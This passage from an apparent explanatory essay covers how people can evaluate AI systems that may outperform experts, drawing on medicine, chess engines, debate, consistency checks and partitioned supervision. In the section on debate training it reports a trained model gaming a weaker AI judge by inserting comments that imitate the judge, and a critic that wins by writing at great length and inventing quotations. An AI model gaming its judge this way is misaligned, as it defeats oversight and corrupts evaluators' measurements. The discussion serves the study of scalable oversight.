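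The models were right 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 percent for the 171 neuroscientists. Experts in the top fifth for self-reported knowledge of the topic were right 66.2 percent of the time. Nobody's opinion determined the right answer, so these results are more direct evidence than a high rating from neuroscientists would be.

A panel might have done much better than its individual members. If nine experts each had a 63.4 percent chance of being right on every item and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 80 percent of the time, almost as often as the models. A real panel would probably gain less because its members would make some of the same mistakes.

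It is also unclear how much prediction the task involves. A model chose whichever version of the abstract it assigned the higher probability, so it could succeed by detecting that an altered result fitted badly with the rest of the text. Luo and colleagues found that the models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, which shows that they used the background and methods. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. But a scientist choosing an experiment has no finished abstract to compare with an altered one. A stricter test would have the models and the experts write down a probability before the experiment, without seeing any abstracts.

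### Patients whose diagnosis is known

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) used 304 difficult, already diagnosed cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price. A language model that had the full case file gave only the findings they requested. Another language model compared the final answer with the published diagnosis.

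Twenty-one general physicians from the United States and Britain correctly diagnosed about 20 percent of their cases. Microsoft's system, which has OpenAI's o3 play a panel of doctors with different roles, correctly diagnosed 80 percent and spent about a fifth less on tests.

That gap is huge, but it is measured against the average of badly equipped physicians. They could not use search engines, reference works or colleagues, whereas a general physician with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist. The journal publishes cases because they are puzzling, so the results don't show how either side handles common complaints such as a sore throat. None of the patients were healthy, so the test would not have penalized a diagnostician who suspected rare diseases everywhere.

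Using only cases with known diagnoses also excludes the cases nobody solved. A model that could solve those would be far better than the experts, but the evaluation can't show this. Real results are also missing when a model orders a medical test that the patient's doctors never ordered. The language model with the case file made up a plausible result in these situations, so that part of the evaluation wasn't based on what had happened to the patient.

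### A hundred thousand mammograms

A trial can test an AI system on new patients instead of old case files. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI system sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

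The important outcome was interval cancer, which was diagnosed up to two years later. Doctors find these cancers between a clear screening and the next appointment, so they include many of the tumours that the readers missed or that grew quickly.

| | Radiologists using AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

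False alarms were no more common with AI. The 12 percent difference in the rate of interval cancers was not statistically significant, even in a trial this large, because such cancers are rare.

The outcomes also make the first row harder to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in one and 355 in the other. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced before the next appointment, the interval cancers should have fallen by about that many, but they fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers must have been growing slowly enough to wait, and some might never have harmed anyone. Further rounds of screening will help show how many were worth finding early.

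The trial tested radiologists using AI, so it doesn't show that the AI itself reads mammograms better than radiologists. The radiologists decided whom to call back, and could dismiss the AI's warning when they saw nothing suspicious. If a tumour was later found where they had dismissed a warning, it counted as an interval cancer against the AI group. The results could therefore have partly hidden any advantage the AI had on its own. Researchers could measure that advantage by comparing the AI's original risk scores with the later diagnoses, including those of women the radiologists did not call back.

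### Advice that nobody follows

Those women received a later diagnosis regardless of what the radiologists decided. But a treatment that doctors refuse to give, like the drug in Manheim's example, has no result to check, and neither does a settlement the client rejects or a research grant the committee turns down. People mostly follow advice they already find plausible, so a record of outcomes can leave out exactly the cases in which a model's judgment is better than its users'.

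Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't is risky, because the two groups differ in other ways. Alexander gives the example of an economy that does badly after one party wins an election. The bad economy may have caused the victory and then continued, so a forecast of what follows a victory can be accurate without measuring the victory's effect.

The best remedy is to choose at random whether to follow the model or the experts, but only in cases where they disagree. Suppose a model and a group of doctors disagree about 10 percent of patients, and following the model in those cases would raise the success rate from 60 to 70 percent. A trial limited to these patients would need about 350 in each arm. A trial of all patients would need about 37,500 in each, because the other 90 percent would get the same treatment in both arms, shrinking the average benefit to one percentage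 point.

An ethics committee would allow such a trial only if informed doctors were uncertain which choice was better. A model far better than those doctors will often make choices that all of them are sure are wrong, and they will not run a trial to test those choices.

In a simulated world, researchers can see the outcomes of both choices. Alexander describes a project at the Forecasting Research Institute that uses *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times. This should show whether models can predict the effect of a decision as well as they predict events. It can't settle whether a particular drug or merger is a good idea, because the game is much simpler than a body or a market.

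### Slow results and partial ones

Even when people follow advice, its results can take too long to appear. A new system waits 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, but the results of a pension plan or a supply contract may take decades. Developers will have replaced the model many times by then. Contests therefore favour questions that resolve within months, and skill at those may not carry over to longer ones. In the meantime, evaluators can check whether a model's long-range forecasts are at least consistent with one another.

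Asking a model to predict past events avoids waiting for outcomes, but the answers may be in its training data. The *Financial Times* took precautions against this when it tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions going back to November 2024, according to Good Judgment. The system only matched the market, and its written reasons for one decision mentioned relying on market-based trackers.

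An accurate record of outcomes can still be a poor guide to who should handle a difficult case. A surgeon can raise their patients' survival rate by refusing the sickest ones, and a lawyer can win every case by taking only easy ones. Evaluators can prevent this distortion by giving the model and the experts the same cases. A lawyer can also win at a cost greater than the sum in dispute. To account for that, evaluators have to measure several outcomes and decide how much each one counts, which again requires expert judgment.

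For some work, the outcome hardly ever depends on quality. Suppose one contract in a hundred leads to a dispute over a certain clause. If the clause is badly drafted, it fails in half of those disputes, and if it is well drafted, it never fails. To detect the difference, an evaluator would need about 1,600 contracts each from the model and the lawyers, and would have to follow them all until they expired. A good lawyer can spot the bad clause in a minute if its flaw is one that good lawyers know about.

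## Whether weaker judges can rank stronger performers

Experts might correctly rank models that have surpassed them if judging work is easier than doing it. For example, a lawyer might spot a bad clause without being able to draft a better one. Evaluators depend on this difference when outcomes are slow or never appear.

### When judging is easier than doing

Judging an answer is much easier than producing it when the judge can check it directly. Finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number can take a computer years, but multiplying them takes an instant. Omissions are harder to judge. To find out whether a legal memo has missed the best argument, a reader has to look for that argument, which is what the memo's author had to do.

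Language models are somewhat better at judging whether an answer is correct than at producing a correct one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and grid puzzles with known answers. Models that solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems judged answers correctly 76 to 91 percent of the time. These scores overstate the advantage, because a judge who approved every answer would be right about 60 to 74 percent of the time.

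A judge can make many errors and still get the ranking right, as long as the errors don't depend on whose work it is. Suppose judges choose the model's work with probability a when it is better, and the expert's with probability b when that is better. If the model's work is better in a share c of comparisons, its win rate is

$$w=ac+(1-b)(1-c)$$

When the two are equally good, c is one half and w = ½ + (a − b)/2, so the score is even if a equals b. If a and b are equal and above one half, the better performer wins more comparisons. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, an equally good model wins only 35 percent of comparisons. A model would have to be better in 80 percent of them to reach an even score.

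This kind of difference is likely when experts compare a model with a colleague, because they can recognise a colleague's good ideas more easily than ideas nobody in their field has had.

### A chess engine ranks the world champions

Chess is a good test of weak judges because researchers can repeat a weak engine's analysis with a stronger one. In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko used the engine Crafty to rank fourteen world champions, from Steinitz to Kramnik. Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the champions.

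Crafty examined over 37,000 positions from 1,397 games in world championship matches. It looked 12 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and gave each possible move a value in pawns. A champion's score was the average loss per move:

$$\text{average loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum\left|\text{value of Crafty's best move}-\text{value of the move played}\right|$$

Guid and Bratko began their analysis at move 12 because recent champions benefit from a century of research on openings. They also left out positions that were clearly won or lost, where good players often choose a safe move over the best one.

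They measured each position's complexity by how often, and how significantly, Crafty's top-ranked move changed as it searched deeper. This let them estimate how the champions would have done if all had faced equally complex positions.

| Champion | Average loss per move | Average complexity | Expected loss at equal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.275 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.323 | 0.105 |
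| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.319 | 0.130 |
| Euwe | 0.178 | 0.355 | 0.175 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.410 | 0.222 |

Capablanca came first, but he had the simplest positions of the fourteen, and Kramnik moved ahead of him after the adjustment. As a check, Guid and Bratko compared the difference between two opponents' average losses with the results of their games. They found a correlation of 0.89, so Crafty's values did capture something that helps players win.

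### A tone-deaf judge?

Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measures how closely a player resembles Crafty. Crafty would rank first by definition, and engines stronger than Crafty would tend to rank in reverse order of strength, because the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty. He also gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty marked down. It penalized Kasparov by more than two pawns for a crushing bishop move against Nigel Short, and did not include the move among its twenty best.

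Other readers had also objected that Crafty was too weak for the task. Bratko and Guid answered them with a simple calculation, in a letter that appeared alongside Riis's article but was not a response to it. Suppose each position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p, the engine finds it with probability p_c, and each picks at random among the inferior moves when it errs. The engine's choice then matches the player's with probability

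$$p'=p\,p_c+\frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

With ten inferior moves and an engine that is right 70 percent of the time, players who are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time score 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9. The scores are much too low, but the order is right, and the third player gains nothing from being as strong as the engine. Gaps between players shrink to 67 percent of their true size. In this model, the order stays right as long as the engine does better than choosing moves at random. With only one inferior move, the shrinking factor is 2r − 1, where r is the fraction of the time the engine is right, the same as for an imperfect answer key.

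Averaging over many moves removes most of the noise. Suppose Crafty typically misjudges a move by half a pawn, sometimes in the player's favour and sometimes against. Over 2,500 moves, the error in a player's average falls to about 0.01 pawns. That is much smaller than the 0.13-pawn gap between Capablanca and Steinitz, but larger than the 0.005-pawn gap between Capablanca and Kramnik.

But all this assumes that the engine's mistakes are independent of the player's. Riis's point about Crafty judging itself shows how this can fail, since an engine that is right 70 percent of the time agrees with itself 100 percent of the time. An engine that favours one style can also misrank players. Suppose an attacking player finds the best move 90 percent of the time and the engine also chooses half of those moves, while a quiet player finds it 80 percent of the time and the engine also chooses four in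 five of those. Leaving aside mistakes they share with the engine, the attacker scores 45 percent and the quiet player 64. As with a flawed answer key, analysing more games would not correct the ranking.

### Deeper searches and stronger engines

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested how much the ranking depended on Crafty's strength by varying its search from 2 to 12 plies. Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz kept their places at every depth. The researchers also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the best score in 95 percent of the combinations of sample and depth.

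Guid and Bratko report in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that three stronger engines gave similar results. At every depth, all three ranked Capablanca first, followed by a control group of other players, then Euwe, then Steinitz. When the strongest engine, Rybka 3, ranked all fourteen champions, the order was broadly the same as Crafty's, but Kasparov moved ahead of Karpov and Fischer did significantly better. Guid and Bratko concluded that an engine's style may affect the ranking, but only to a limited extent.

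Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta were less convinced. In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, they pointed out that the ranking changed with search depth and that only the highest- and lowest-ranked players seemed to have a settled place. They also warned that programmers might have tuned an engine on a particular champion's games, which would make it favor that champion's style.

Agreement between engines can't rule out a bias they share. Riis had predicted that even much stronger engines would favour safe players over attackers. A later ranking used a far stronger engine, Stockfish on a 640-processor cluster, to analyse 26,000 of the champions' games. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) gives the results for the champions' best years. Magnus Carlsen, who became champion after the first study, came first, followed by Kramnik, Fischer and Kasparov. Capablanca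 is not among the ten players in the table. This ranking used different games and a different criterion, so the strength of the engine may not explain why he dropped.

The chess studies are good evidence that a weak judge can detect large differences between strong performers, but not that it can rank close rivals. They are also a favourable case, because every performer was human and the judge was a machine. When experts compare a model with a colleague, the colleague has had the same training as the judges, much as if Crafty had ranked a copy of itself against Stockfish. Experts are therefore probably better at ranking two models than at ranking a model against one of their peers.

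### Giving the judge a critic

Crafty had no help, but a human judge can ask a stronger model what to check. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Samuel Bowman and colleagues studied in 2022 whether non-experts could approach expert accuracy on difficult questions with a language model's help. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

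Two things limit what these early successes show. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy a weaker baseline than asking a model for its honest opinion. Debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so part of that advantage came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. An expert judging a model's work usually has the evidence but may not see what follows from it.

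Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, and no one was assigned a position to defend. In one condition, the stronger model only argued for its own answer. In the other, a second copy of the model also critiqued the answer, stating whether it agreed and why. Judges were scored from 0 to 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

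| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone (%) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74 and 65 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68 and 59 | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65 and 52 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63 and 13 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 and 29 | +15.7 |

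In the first row, the judge's score rose from 69 to 83, close to the 84 scored by a judge of the stronger model's own size with the same critic. But part of the gain came from the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the critic added only 7.3 points. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

In the second and third rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the gap between judge and performer does not explain why it failed there. The judges also checked less themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the share in which gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself fell from 82 to 31 percent.

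Claude Opus 4.5 rejected correct answers to puzzles it could not solve, which is the error that matters most for hidden superiority. The critic's first opinion led it to accept 33 percentage points more of the correct answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. The critic helped the judge recognise work beyond its own ability, but only because the critic was right much more often than not. A critic that is a copy of the performer may make the same mistakes, and a judge who trusts it will then be more confident in its wrong judgments.

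### Human judges gain less than the headline suggests

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic aircraft ever had a commercial market. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again.

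| Judges | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, with weighted votes | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |

The improvement in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent is statistically significant. But people started below the 50 percent that guessing would give, because the study deliberately included many who held a false belief about the topic. There were apparently about 92 judges, based on the percentages, and with so few, 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. So debate corrected some false beliefs, but a single person who had read a debate was still an unreliable judge.

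Results for AI judges are just as uneven. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements together instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 percent on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

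### When the performer learns to please the judge

A judge's accuracy can also fall over time if developers train a model on its verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

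Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that imitated the judge, which appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. Accuracy reached 77.3 percent when the model was trained on the right answers.

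A judge that solved two-thirds of the problems could therefore guide a model to solve three-quarters, which is encouraging. But the critic learned to exploit the judge. It won almost every debate by writing at great length until the researchers limited its words, and it invented quotations when facing a deliberately weakened judge. An evaluator who relied on a measurement of the judge's accuracy from before training would have overestimated its accuracy afterwards. Evaluators therefore need to measure the judge's accuracy again for each new model, especially one trained on similar verdicts.

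### Does accuracy carry over to questions without known answers?

Kenton and colleagues call this the most critical open question about debate. A critic of a program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge can work through that input. But a critic of a legal strategy can often offer only another opinion, and the judge may have no way to tell a sound objection from one that is merely plausible.

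Questions with known answers are also a biased sample because, like the published diagnoses, they leave out the cases nobody has solved, which may be where a model has surpassed every expert. Judges who are right on 90 percent of questions with known answers might be right on 60 percent of unsolved ones, or on fewer than half where the whole field shares a mistake.

Evaluators can reduce this bias by using cases that experts first got wrong and later corrected. The backgammon opening that nearly all experts rejected would have been a good test in 1990, and the physics problems whose writers found errors in their own solutions would be good tests now. Judges who haven't heard about the correction would see both answers without being told which is the corrected one. Their verdicts would show how often they recognise a better answer that their field has rejected, which is the most important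 ability for evaluating a superior model. Such cases are rare, and each one becomes useless once the correction is well known.

*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes a way to test a judge without known answers. The judge labels an item and then produces a similar item that should get the same label for the same reasons. A verifier chooses at random between two checks of whether the items match. Under the paper's assumptions, a judge who doesn't know how to label the items has a one in four chance of passing each round, and so about a 1.6 percent chance of passing three. In one experiment, a language model passed on 81 percent of items when it knew how to label that kind of item and 28 percent when it didn't. The method assumes that a stated list of criteria determines the right label, so it can show that a judge applies those criteria consistently but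 not that the criteria are right.

### Hiding known items among the real ones

In practice, evaluators can measure the judges' accuracy during the evaluation itself and use it to correct the verdict:

1. Collect pairs of work by the model and by experts where the better piece is known. Some should be pairs the model won, and others pairs the expert won.
2. Mix them with the real pairs, in the same format and with the same time limit, so that judges can't tell which are which.
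3. Use the hidden pairs to estimate a and b, the judges' accuracy when the model is better and when the expert is better.
4. Correct the win rate on the real pairs.

The correction comes from solving the win-rate formula for c:

$$c=\frac{w+b-1}{a+b-1}$$

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the two accuracies from items that people have also labelled.

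Suppose judges prefer the model's work in 200 of 400 real pairs. Among the hidden pairs, they choose the model's work in 70 of the 100 where the model is better, and the expert's work in 90 of the 100 where the expert is better. The formula gives c = 0.4/0.6, so the model is better in 67 percent of the real pairs, even though the judges chose it in only half. Averaging the two accuracies into a single r of 0.8 would give 50 percent.

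The estimate of c is much less precise with fewer hidden pairs. With 100 of each kind, the 95 percent interval runs from about 53 to 80 percent, but with 20 of each kind it runs from about 42 to 92 percent, which no longer shows that the model is ahead. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had a more severe version of this problem when it checked whether language models had recommended titles that a catalogue contains. One catalogue had only three labelled examples of titles it did not contain, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue fell below zero.

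The correction also magnifies errors when judges are weak, because it divides by a + b − 1. In Huang and colleagues' study, the specialists who checked claims without help were right 60.8 percent of the time. If a and b were both that low, the divisor would be about 0.22, and a 4-point error in the win rate would become an error of about 18 points in c.

A judge's accuracy on one model's work may not apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same accuracy estimates for both models can bias the comparison between them, especially when the divisor is small. Evaluators can test for this by comparing the judge's errors on each model's work. The study of recommenders did so because its judge came from the same company as one of the four models it judged. The judge's errors lowered that model's rate by 4.1 percentage points and the others'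 by 3.9, so there was no sign of favouritism.

The hidden pairs will never exactly match the real ones, so evaluators should also report how large an error in the estimates of a and b would reverse the verdict. If a + b is above 1, the model is ahead whenever w exceeds ½ + (a − b)/2. For example, a model that wins 65 percent of comparisons is ahead unless judges are at least 30 percentage points better at recognising its good work than at recognising the experts'.

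## Checks that do not need the right answer

Hidden pairs can measure a judge only on cases where somebody already knows which piece of work is better. Four other methods don't need such cases, because they rely on things people can check even when they can't solve the problem, such as whether two answers contradict each other or whether one step of a solution is wrong.

### Contradictions prove an error

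Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage. Someone who knows nothing about football can see that at least one of these forecasts is wrong, though not which one.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a general method for testing a model without knowing the right answers. The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the model each one separately, and looks for answers that violate that relation. The paper applies the method to chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions.

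Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, gives each position a value from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the game, so the value should stay the same. The value should also stay the same after the engine's own recommended move. In 200,000 positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the value by more than 0.05 in 19.1 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.08 percent. One rotation raised White's estimated chance of winning from 1 to 71 percent. In a position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent, then at 0 after the move it had recommended for Black.

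A search designed to find contradictions turned up as many as 40 times more large ones than random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions can be misleading.

The forecasters were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. For the first two rules in the table, a strong violation is a discrepancy of more than 20 percentage points. The other two rules have their own scales.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo (%) | Strong violations, GPT-4 (%) |
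|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100 percent | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Running totals never fall, and record times never rise | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 |

People often disagree about the right legal decision, but some pairs of decisions are clearly unreasonable together. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with versions of each record altered to be better or worse. In about 5 percent of cases, the model denied bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. They also tested a smaller model trained to detect human rights violations. When they reworded the fact that this model weighted most heavily, half of its findings of "no violation" flipped.

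### Always answering 50 percent

Passing these tests proves little, because someone who answers 50 percent to every question passes both. They pass the first because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and the second because their answer never changes.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules, and a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of them. One rule it fails is that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both. Its first two answers multiply to 0.25, but it gives 0.5 for the chance of both. Even passing all ten rules would not show that a forecaster is accurate. Someone who invents one future and answers every question as if that future were certain never breaks a rule, but may be wrong about nearly everything.

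Failing a test proves an error, but the error may be small. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 + g, the two forecasts are off by at least g in total. The Brier score suffers least when each is off by g/2, which makes it on average g²/4 worse than the score of someone who knows the true probabilities. GPT-4's average discrepancy on this rule was 0.10. A discrepancy of that size can add as little as 0.0025 to the Brier score, far less than the gap of about 0.02 between GPT-4.5 and top human forecasters. A forecaster with many small contradictions can therefore be more accurate than people who have none, just as Leela is better at chess than people who would never misjudge a rotated board.

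Inconsistent models tend to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared how much a range of language models contradicted themselves with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. For the rule about the chance of both A and B, the correlation was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule about an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Part of the correlation arises because better models are often both more consistent and more accurate.

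Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and adjusts the answers to make them consistent with each other. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. If developers trained models to pass such checks, the correlation between consistency and accuracy might disappear.

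### An answer stands until a critic finds an error

People can recognise many other errors once someone points them out. Checking a fifty-page proof may be too hard for anyone available, but checking whether a counterexample refutes one step is much easier. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to compare models on questions that may have no trusted answer key.

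A witness is a piece of evidence that proves an answer wrong and that a person can check by reading only a small part of the answer. A counterexample, a failed test case or a slip in the algebra can all be witnesses. A critique is a claim of error together with its witness. An answer is critique-resilient if the critics taking part produce no critique that a checker upholds within a fixed limit on effort. A critique-resilient answer may still be wrong, and a better critic might refute it.

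Each contest has a questioner and an answerer, both of them models, and goes through two stages:

1. The questioner writes a question and its own answer to it. If the answerer shows that this answer is wrong or that the question makes no sense, the question is void. This prevents a model from winning by asking things that nobody can answer.
2. The answerer then gives its own answer, and the questioner either accepts it or submits a critique. The answerer wins if the questioner accepts the answer or the critique fails. The questioner wins if the critique succeeds or the answerer has no answer.

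When the two disagree about a critique, they can debate it, and the other models then vote. A unanimous vote is final; otherwise the dispute goes to a human.

Marro and colleagues turn the results into a ranking with a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{answerer } b \text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_b-\alpha_a-\delta_{a,i})}}$$

Here β_b is the answerer's strength, α_a is the questioner's skill at writing hard questions and finding errors, and δ_{a,i} is how much harder question i is than that questioner's usual ones. A question's difficulty is inferred from how models do on it, so nobody has to estimate it beforehand.

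### Eight models in mathematics

Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area and tried to answer the others' questions. The answerer won 1,226 of the 1,897 valid contests.

DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked well ahead of the other four models, with GPT-3.5 last. Strengths fitted to some of the questions correctly predicted 92.2 percent of results on the rest, compared with 64.6 percent for always guessing the more common result. The ranking also correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' ranking on three mathematics competitions. But the top four models scored above 80 percent in every competition and the other four below 30, so the correlations mainly show that the method can tell strong models from weak ones. They are weaker evidence about the order within each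 group, which matters more when comparing a model with the best experts.

To see whether judges weaker than the contestants would be good enough, Marro and colleagues replaced the human checkers with each of the models in turn. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.98 or higher, even when GPT-3.5 was the checker. But only 61 claims had reached a human, 44 of them about answers, so the rankings would probably have changed little whoever decided those claims. GPT-3.5 also tended to agree with the humans on individual claims, which is more direct evidence but comes from few cases. The humans held master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, but they could use language models to help them understand a problem, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of such models.

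In 1,201 of the contests, the questioner accepted the answer, so nobody else examined it, and a mistake that both models made would have counted as a win.

### Work that is weak without being wrong

The method needs a field where a critic can usually show that a wrong answer is wrong by pointing to checkable evidence. Marro and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason, and they warn against extending the method to fields such as policy analysis or creative writing. In those fields, and in judging legal strategy, a critic can often offer only another opinion.

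Some professional work contains checkable errors. For example, a critic could show someone without legal training that a legal memo cites an invented case or misquotes a clause. But a memo with no such errors may still recommend a poor strategy. A test that counts only provable errors would favour authors who say little and take no risks. Marro and colleagues partly address this by letting critics object that an answer leaves out steps needed to verify it. This can catch a gap in a proof, but not an unimaginative research proposal that is complete, clear and free of errors.

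### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes nobody can name the right answer, but several people can each exclude a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what is making a patient ill but still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions.

Suppose each question has K options, each belonging to a different specialist. For every question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is correct. If the specialist says no, the evaluator excludes it. Because the choice was random, the excluded option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

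A model that has the right answer never picks the excluded option. A model that is wrong has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that it is the excluded one is 1/(K − 1). If the model's accuracy is A, the rate e at which it picks the excluded option is therefore

$$e=\frac{1-A}{K-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=1-(K-1)e$$

With four options, a model that picks the excluded option 5 percent of the time is right 85 percent of the time. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer to any of these questions.

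But an exclusion contains less information than a right answer. With K options and an accuracy of A, the evaluator needs n(1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions to get an estimate as precise as one from n right answers. That is about 3.4 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 85 percent, and 71 times as many with sixteen options and an accuracy of 20 percent.

Yin and colleagues' results show the same pattern. On a medical exam, the average estimate from three samples of 300 exclusions was 92.67 percent, and the full answer key gave 92.66 percent. In a task of sorting Japanese financial reports into sixteen industries, exclusions gave an estimate of 10.8 percent with a standard deviation of more than 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4 percent. However, Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments confirm the algebra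 but don't show how reliably specialists rule out wrong answers.

### When the exclusions are wrong or too easy

Suppose four specialists cover 1,000 patients, and a model diagnoses every patient correctly. If each patient is assigned to one specialist at random, about 250 will see the specialist in their disease. If specialists miss 10 percent of the cases in their own field, they will wrongly exclude the true diagnosis for 25 of these patients. They also correctly exclude their own disease for the other 750, which makes 775 exclusions in total. The model's diagnosis is the excluded one in 25 of those, or 3.2 percent, so the formula gives the perfect model an accuracy of only 90 percent. Specialists are most likely to miss unusual cases, where a superior model would be most useful.

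The opposite error, overestimating accuracy, occurs if specialists choose which options to exclude. They tend to exclude the obviously wrong ones, which a good model never picks. A model that picks the same tempting wrong answer on 15 percent of questions would then never pick an excluded option, and the formula would put its accuracy at 100 percent. Evaluators prevent this by choosing the specialist at random, so they can't just reuse exclusions from patients' files, which doctors chose themselves.

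### The better reasoner predicts the other

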